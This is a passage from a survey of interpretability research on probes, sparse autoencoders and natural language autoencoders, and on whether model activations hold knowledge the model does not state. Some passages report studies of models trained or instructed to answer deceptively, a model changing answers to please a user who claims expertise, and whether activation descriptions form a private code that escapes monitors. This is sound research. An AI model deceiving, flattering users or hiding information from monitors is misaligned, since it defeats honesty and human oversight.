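External knowledge is K computed from the model's output probabilities. The score can be, for example, the probability of generating the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. Internal knowledge is K computed from the scores of a linear probe, which reads the activation after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal K is clearly higher than any external K.

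In one example, the question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
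| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, so a perfect K shows only that the answers are ranked correctly, and doesn't imply that the probe or the model is certain of them.

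To keep the probe from learning such facts from its training labels, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. They chose questions the model had answered correctly and paired each correct answer with a wrong one the model had also produced. This taught the probe to compare answers to the same question rather than detect which questions were easy for the model.

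Internal knowledge exceeded the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the true answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. This is good evidence for the stronger version of the unspoken-content claim, that a model sometimes cannot state what its activations hold. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, for people too, and the probe could rank the true answer only because the researchers had added it to the candidates.

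Researchers can also create such a gap deliberately through training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cites an experiment by Mallen and colleagues on models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. Probes on the middle layers could still recover the correct answers.

### Hidden knowledge or a bad cutoff?

Some information that seems hidden is only one step from the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small open model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion. Half the conclusions followed from their premises, but the model answered YES every time. A probe trained on arguments with other logical structures still distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96.

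The model answers YES when the margin, which is the score of the token "YES" minus the score of "NO", is above zero. Suppose the margin is usually about 4 for valid conclusions and 2 for invalid ones. The model then always answers YES, but the margins still distinguish the two groups. In the experiment, the margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and so did putting four worked examples in the prompt.

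The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in the smallest model and only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. The probe also detected plausibility as well as logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.82, because many of the false conclusions were implausible by themselves. On conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered its AUC from 0.92 to 0.59.

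A bad cutoff can't explain the gap in factual knowledge, because K depends only on how the answers to each question are ranked, which a cutoff doesn't change. A bad cutoff is a bigger problem for studies that compare a probe's AUC with a model's decisions. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers detected 45.1% of the hazards. The AUC measures how well the probe ranks cases, whereas the detection rate is the share of hazards the model flagged at one cutoff. The 53-point difference between them therefore doesn't measure hidden knowledge, although the paper describes it as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

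### Can reasoning bring the answer out?

A model may also fail to answer a question because of how someone asks it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article's text up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, including two that reversed the fact. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which famous band made its debut at that club.

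The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that appears hidden may consist of facts that models can state when given the right prompt.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, which have no steps to work through. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B. Reasoning first increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Some of the benefit came from extra computation, since even repeating "Let me think." helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. But most of it seemed to come from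 recalling related facts. The researchers listed the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that gave away its answer. When they put this list in the prompt, the model recovered most of the gain with reasoning turned off.

In these cases, writing words helped the model reach information it already had. Both experiments measured answers, not activations, so they don't show whether reasoning produces the answers a probe would rank first. They do make it risky to conclude that a model cannot state something just because it failed to in short answers, even 1,000 of them.

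### Did the probe learn the task itself?

A powerful probe might use activations only to identify words, and learn everything else from its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with made-up labels. They first trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "spider" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

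selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra layer hardly improved accuracy on parts of speech, but made the probe much better at memorising the random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues disagree with choosing probes by selectivity. They argue that if probing means measuring how much information an activation holds about a property, learning the task is the same as finding that information, so the most accurate probe is best. They compared BERT's activations with a control that used only the identity of each word. BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech than the control in only five of eleven languages. Simple probes are still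 useful for finding what a later layer could easily extract.

Researchers now often design controls to rule out a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

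Memorisation does not plausibly explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because the probe was linear and the test facts were not in its training data. For many other claims about hidden knowledge, the more important control is to test how well someone could predict the same thing without the activations.

### Could an outsider have made the same prediction?

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, before a model had written any code, a probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests. The probe's AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for a prediction from prompt length. Prompt length is a weak baseline, though, because a programmer would also get some idea of the task's difficulty from reading it.

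The advantage can almost disappear with stronger baselines. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations were at most about three percentage points better than features of the prompt, including the question's category, at predicting whether answers would be correct. Their advantage was 7.4 points for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. This makes sense because refusing is something the model does, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

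Baselines don't always perform as well as probes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, and included requests with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 to 23 points higher than a classifier that used only word counts.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correct answers better than another model's activations do. For example, they trained probes on Qwen's activations and on Llama's to predict whether Qwen would answer a question correctly. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over those of the best other model. One reason is that models tend to get the same questions right. Each pair agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so signs that one model will succeed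 are also signs that the other will.

Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on maths questions. The factual advantage grew in deeper layers, which is consistent with a model retrieving facts from its own memory. Activations seem to hold some private information about which facts a model can retrieve, but much of what probes detect is how hard a question is.

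### Does the model use what the probe reads?

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers can erase it and see what changes. If v is a direction of length 1, the activation without it is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

For h = (3, 1, −2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing h's component along v gives (1.44, −1.08, −2), whose dot product with v is zero. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) applies a version of this test to questions about which of two things causes the other. According to the paper, models can encode the direction of causation even when their yes-or-no answers don't express it.

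Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B after instructing the model to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe's and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

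Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. In a test on held-out statements with a larger set of features, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%, so the features that only the probe relied on also had some effect on the model's answers. When removing the shared features changed an answer, it nearly always changed it from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct, so the removal did not make the model honest.

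A model's activations can contain information that the model never uses. Such information is weak evidence that the model has computed something that it leaves out of its output. The edits to Othello-GPT are stronger evidence, because changing the model's representation of a particular square changed its predicted moves to match.

### When probes fail on new data

A probe may also detect something other than its label suggests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes trained to detect the intent behind a prompt on 29 datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time during training. The AUC was 0.998 on datasets included in training, but the best type of probe averaged 0.918 on the ones left out. The paper concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and surface features of the training data.

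Truth probes can even get true and false backwards when a statement is negated. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the AUC was close to zero, so the probes consistently ranked false negated statements above true ones. Perhaps they detected whether the words belonged together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not in France". In the middle layers, the probes handled negation well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) also found problems with negation and with new collections of medical questions, but switching between formal and informal language made little difference.

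*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to please a user who claimed to be an expert. They did no better when the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, which made a true statement the unexpected one.

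A probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one, which suggests that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it. But steering along this direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. The general direction may therefore contribute little to the model's answers, even though it can be used to detect truth across all the datasets.

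### A probe can find only what people can label

All these probes started from labels that somebody could write down, such as "valid", "hazardous" or "made by Volvo". If a model had a concept that people had never thought of, no one would know which texts to label as examples of it. Someone could sort texts by a quality they recognise but can't name, and a probe might learn to do the same, but the concept would still come from the person rather than the model.

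A probe might also find an unfamiliar concept by accident. For example, a model might track some property of programming tasks that no programmer has noticed and that makes its code likely to fail. A probe trained to predict whether the code will pass could pick up that property. But the probe would output only a probability of passing, so the researcher could not tell whether it had found a new concept or the ordinary difficulty of the task. Supervised probes therefore can't show by themselves that a model holds unnamed concepts.

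Trained probes can't show that a model holds concepts language can't express. Researchers train a probe on labels they chose, so anything it finds already has a name, even if the model didn't use it. A probe may fail because the information is missing or is stored in a form the probe can't detect. The researchers may also have chosen the wrong labels, as they did when they labelled Othello-GPT's discs "black" and "white". To look for concepts that people haven't named, researchers need to find directions without labels and then work out what those directions represent.

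## What do sparse autoencoders find, and what do they leave unexplained?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, so it could find a concept that no researcher thought to look for. Most of the features examined closely represent familiar things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. But many features are hard to describe, and the autoencoder never reconstructs activations exactly. Small dictionaries and errors in the method explain part of these gaps, and nobody has shown that unnamed concepts explain the rest.

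*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an unexpected feature in a small one-layer model. One feature was active mainly on letters in base64, a code that writes computer data as random-looking strings of letters, digits and symbols. Another was active mainly on digits in these strings, but a third followed no obvious rule. The first clue was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This third feature turned out to be active on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. English has no single word for such strings, but a short phrase describes them. Probably no one would have thought to train a probe for them.

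### How the method works

The encoder calculates a strength for each of m features from the activation h:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

Each feature has its own detection vector w_i and bias b_i. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction v_i by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m

Training adjusts all these vectors and biases to make a loss as small as possible. If every direction has length 1, the loss is

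|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

averaged over many activations. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so a larger λ leads to fewer active features.

Suppose d = 2, c = 0, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, for a total strength of 7. It also equals 5 times the third direction, for a total strength of 5. The second solution has the lower loss because its total strength is lower. The method relies on the assumption that the sparsest description is right, so it would give the wrong answer here if the language model had combined the first two features.

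The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 1, the best strength for the third direction is 4.5, because lowering it from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the error but takes 0.5 off the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by dropping the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

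### The large dictionaries of 2023 and 2024

Bricken and colleagues showed that the method could work on a small model, but left open whether it would work on a large one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-4 a few weeks later.

| Model | Source of the activations | Number of features | Features that were never active |
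|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | feed-forward layer | 512 to 131,072 | 4% of a dictionary of 4,096 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% |
| GPT-4 | residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | up to 16 million | 7% of the largest dictionary |

In Claude, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. Many features were quite general. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Some features clearly affected the output. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for addition to be active, Claude treated a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as if it added them, and answered 3.

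Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with versions rebuilt from a sparse autoencoder's 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the increase in prediction error with the increase caused by setting the whole residual stream to zero. Zeroing the stream is so harmful that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

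The studies measure less exactly how many features people can understand. In the one-layer model, a researcher scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the researcher could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. Gao and colleagues found that most features in GPT-2 seemed interpretable, but many in GPT-4 were active on text that did not fit a single concept well.

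### How researchers label a feature

Nobody can read through millions of features, so researchers have language models label them. The researchers run the autoencoder on a large collection of text and save passages that activate each feature, often the ones that activate it most strongly. A language model reads these passages and writes a label, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge".

To score the label, researchers give it to a language model along with new passages. In simulation scoring, the model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the true values. Detection scoring takes less compute because the model only has to pick out the passages on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, researchers mark some tokens in the passages, and the model judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. Templeton and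 colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate how well a label matched each passage, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match.

A label can get a high score and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scored well. Suppose a collection of text contains 1,000 uses of "stop", and 100 of them are in these two phrases. The label covers all 100 uses that activate the feature, so its recall is 100%. But only 100 of the 1,000 uses it covers activate the feature, so its precision is 10%. A test with few examples of "stop" in other phrases would miss this problem. Gao and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

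Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every feature in dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a small Pythia model. The labels' average detection score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A quarter scored below 0.62, so many labels were only slightly better than guessing.

### Why some features have no good label

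A low score can mean that the labelling model missed a pattern that people could describe. For example, the passages that most strongly activated the base64 feature looked like gibberish until someone decoded them. A feature can also be one part of a larger structure, like the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each covered a range of line lengths. Its label might then make sense only alongside the labels of neighbouring features.

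Other features seem to be accidents of training. Gao and colleagues often found pairs of features with nearly opposite directions, in which the less active one appeared to have no meaning. They suspect it cancelled out errors in the other. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature's label fitted less well when the feature was only weakly active. This could happen if the learned direction differs slightly from the one the model uses.

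The unnamed-concept claim needs features for which none of these explanations works, and which appear again when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

### What is in the part that features miss?

A better candidate for content beyond language might be the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which by definition no feature in the dictionary captures. Part of this error comes from ordinary concepts that the dictionary lacks features for. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept had a feature depended mainly on how often it occurred in text. A dictionary with N active features typically had a feature for a concept that occurred about once in N tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion active features,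 even if it has an ordinary name.

A larger dictionary may not remove all of the error, however. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the share of variance that their GPT-4 dictionaries left unexplained. One part of it shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the other depends only on k, the number of active features:

e^(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 32, about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained even with infinitely many features. For k = 128, it would be about 18%.

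Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the original activation:

h − ĥ = Bh + r

Here Bh is the linear error, and r is the nonlinear error that the matrix cannot predict. The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries had less linear error, presumably because they included features that smaller ones lacked. In the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed about the same, as long as the number of active features did too. It fell somewhat in other layers.

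The nonlinear error has at least four possible explanations: noise, flaws in the autoencoder, curved features and unnamed concepts. Gao and colleagues suggested noise, meaning variation with no structure that a dictionary could use. When they trained autoencoders on random numbers, the error fell by only about 3% each time the dictionary doubled in size, compared with about 16% for GPT-2's activations. If activations contain both structure and noise, the error would therefore appear to stop shrinking as the dictionary grows.

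But when Engels and colleagues added the nonlinear error r back to the reconstructed activations, the model's predictions improved by roughly as much as the size of r would suggest. Useless noise would not have improved them, so this is evidence, though not decisive, that r is not pure noise. Since r = h − ĥ − Bh, it includes any mistakes in the reconstruction ĥ, and adding it back may help only because it corrects them.

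Little of the autoencoder's nonlinear error comes from its encoder, which chooses features in a single step. Engels and colleagues tried a slower method that searches for the best features in the same dictionary. It reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The dictionary itself could still be flawed.

Curved features could also produce an error that hardly shrinks. An autoencoder can cover a curve with short, straight pieces, and doubling the number of pieces halves the gaps between them. Halving the gaps on a ten-dimensional surface would take 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many pieces. The weekday circle is simple enough to cover well, so the problem would have to come from more complicated shapes. Researchers could test this with dictionaries that allow features of several dimensions, which should leave a much smaller error if curves are the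 cause.

If unnamed concepts caused the error and each had its own direction, a second autoencoder trained on the error should find them as clear features that are hard to label. Engels and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and the labels for its features were about five percentage points less accurate. The nonlinear error therefore seems to contain fewer undiscovered features than the linear error, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The test provides little evidence about concepts that a model stores in a form other than individual directions.

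None of this supports the claim that the residual stream holds concepts human language cannot express. The unexplained variance is the variation in activations that a sum of a few learned directions fails to reconstruct, and a description in words does not have to take the form of such a sum.

### Do the features belong to the model?

An odd feature is weak evidence of a machine concept if another training run does not reproduce it. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only their random initialization. They paired the features of the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if both the detection vectors and the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in the small Pythia model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, for which the dictionaries were four times as large. After nine runs on Pythia, about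 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any other run.

Some unmatched features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The closest feature in the other dictionary was active on short groups of characters inside words. A feature that appears in only one dictionary can therefore describe a real pattern in text, even if it is not a basic unit of the model. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the model's concepts. They also suggest that different runs may approximate the same curved features in different ways.

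Dictionaries that penalise total strength, as in the loss above, agreed more often than TopK dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that good performance doesn't guarantee agreement.

Features also split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows, which researchers call feature splitting. Claude's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Such features have no names, but phrases like "the word 'the' in mathematical writing" describe them well.

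Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, feature labels for the random version, which had learned nothing, got fuzzing scores similar to those of feature labels for the trained version. One likely reason is that a random network still gives each token its own consistent vector. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for the token "spider", and "the word spider" is an accurate label for it.

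The features did differ in how abstract they were. In random networks, they tended to be active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while in trained models they covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they also found many features for single tokens and could make little sense of the others. A good label score therefore shows that a feature follows a pattern in text, but not that the model learned a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related doubt about the autoencoders themselves, because versions with some parts frozen at random values did only modestly worse than fully trained ones.

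### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model may have a fixed set of features and that dictionaries recover it gradually, although the results above seem to suggest that no such set exists. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and assume that at most K of the model's M features, which they call atomic, are active at once. If the features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features. Any dictionary with fewer than M features in total must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

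Their main result, the recovery principle, covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. Let p_i be the probability that atomic feature i is active in a text, and number the features from most to least common. A good dictionary of size m recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M)

where C is a constant. In other words, a feature is safe if it is common enough compared with all the features beyond the first m combined. The theorem also requires the right number of active features and no pair of features that always occur together.

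An example from the paper shows why small dictionaries don't simply end up with concepts of their own. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for both. But to describe a tree alone, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so they would need as many words as if they had named the tree and the pavement separately.

The principle leads to three predictions. Many features of a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both sets of texts. And very large dictionaries should contain both general features and their more specific versions, even if the general ones are missing from medium-sized dictionaries.

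Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes, at the same similarity threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. This is far more than the theorem guarantees. For example, if the frequency of features fell as 1/i², the theorem would guarantee only about √4,096 = 64 matches, ignoring the constant, but about 2,900 features matched.

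Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gave overlaps of at most 15% and usually close to zero. Similarities between the texts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the overlap between dictionaries.

To test the third prediction, the researchers looked for features for spelling, places and species. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, because more specific features were active instead. In the largest dictionary, the share rose back to 95%.

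Peng and colleagues explain this with mixtures of features, which they call molecules. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn each atomic feature separately. The researchers also found that general features no longer disappeared when they allowed more active features in the smaller dictionaries, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active features.

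Molecules could also explain some features that are hard to label. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, one was active on texts about mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had a separate feature for each, so someone who saw only the smaller dictionary could have mistaken the combination for a single strange machine concept.

The theory fits part of what Paulo and Belrose found, since the most frequently active features were generally the ones that all their runs shared. But Peng and colleagues did not test the residual stream of a model that writes text, and they name this as a next step. Persistence also doesn't prove that a model uses a feature, because a pattern in the texts themselves could reappear in many dictionaries, as single tokens do in random networks.

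If the theory holds for residual streams, researchers could use it to check a feature that nobody can label. An accident of training should disappear in other runs, and a molecule should split up in a larger dictionary, while an atomic feature should remain in both cases. Peng and colleagues also compared their largest dictionaries for the two embedding models and found about 11,000 features that were active on similar texts. Their examples, which include mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch, all have names, but these illustrations don't show how many of the 11,000 features lack one.

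## How much of an internal state can be translated into sentences?

With the best current method, researchers can describe an activation in a few paragraphs of English, then rebuild it from that description alone and recover 60–80% of the variance. This is the most direct test yet of whether language can express what a model represents, and the result counts against the idea that most of it cannot be put into words. But the percentage does not measure how much of the activation's meaning the description captures. Descriptions full of implausible statements can score almost as well as ordinary ones, and a similar method missed facts that can be written as a single digit.

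### Asking a model to read an activation

Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt in place of a token's embedding and ask the model what the activation means. Models can answer to some extent without being trained to, and much better after training. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their training included answering classification questions and questions about the instructions the other model had received, and predicting the tokens just before or after the activation.

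These oracles often invent details or answer vaguely. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes four changes to the training that made oracles much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. Researchers also need training questions whose answers they already know, and a question can give away its answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model thinks a user is Russian might guess yes just because the question mentions it.

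### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a training method that needs no questions or known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, h, and describes it in up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of h. Any information ĥ contains about this particular activation must have come through the text.

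A verbalizer initially writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a late layer as input, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be processing at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. After this stage, the pair typically explained 0.3–0.4 of the variance.

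The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and the reward is essentially

r = −|h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor also learns to reduce this error, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's text close to the style of the warm start. The final scores for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were between 0.6 and 0.8.

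Suppose d = 2 and the test has only two activations, (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 1), which is 2 units from each, so the squared distances add up to 8. If the reconstructor returns (1, 1) and (−2, 2), it misses each activation by 1 unit and the squared errors add up to 2. The variance explained is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, although the error is still half the distance to the average. At a score of 0.6 the error is about 63% of that distance, and at 0.8 it is about 45%.

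### Is the description a private code?

The reward does not require the text to make sense to people. The two copies could end up using a code in which "rabbit" stands for a property unrelated to rabbits. In early runs without a warm start, some descriptions became garbled as the score rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Translation would have destroyed a code that depended on particular English words. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, because it removed content. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

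In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) found something similar in a publicly released system for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper measured how far a change to the text turned the rebuilt vector, as a percentage of the angle to the vector for a different conversation. A paraphrase by another model typically turned it by 2.1%, though one in twenty turned it by more than 25%. Shuffling the words turned it by 15.2%. That is a small effect for a change that destroys most sentences, so the reconstructor may rely largely on which words appear and much less on what the sentences mean.

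### False statements that rebuild the right vector

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right about broad themes more often than about details or quotations. A statement was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

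If false statements made the rebuilt vector worse, training should have reduced them. Deleting a true statement did hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. Denamganaï tested this more strictly by comparing each description with alternatives. The right description gave a better reconstruction than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by only one claim, for example "copyright" instead of "trademark", the right description did better just 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered only 35 conversations, so even that small advantage could be chance. Changing one word turned the rebuilt vector by about 1.6°, while the reconstructor missed the true activation by 22°.

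*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the warm start used entirely implausible statements. In the final descriptions, 99.3% of the statements were still implausible, yet the system rebuilt activations nearly as well as one with a normal warm start (0.68 versus 0.70, according to Denamganaï). The normal system's descriptions were not reliable either, since a language model judged only 7.6% of their statements plausible.

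A false description can work because the reconstructor only has to find the right region of the space. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) imagine a description which claims that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might be enough to locate the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score. The description would then identify the activation without explaining it, as an ISBN identifies a book without describing its contents.

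Because of these failures, researchers need tests that check one claim at a time. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) runs such tests on artificial stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so researchers can compute what each activation contains without relying on a judge.

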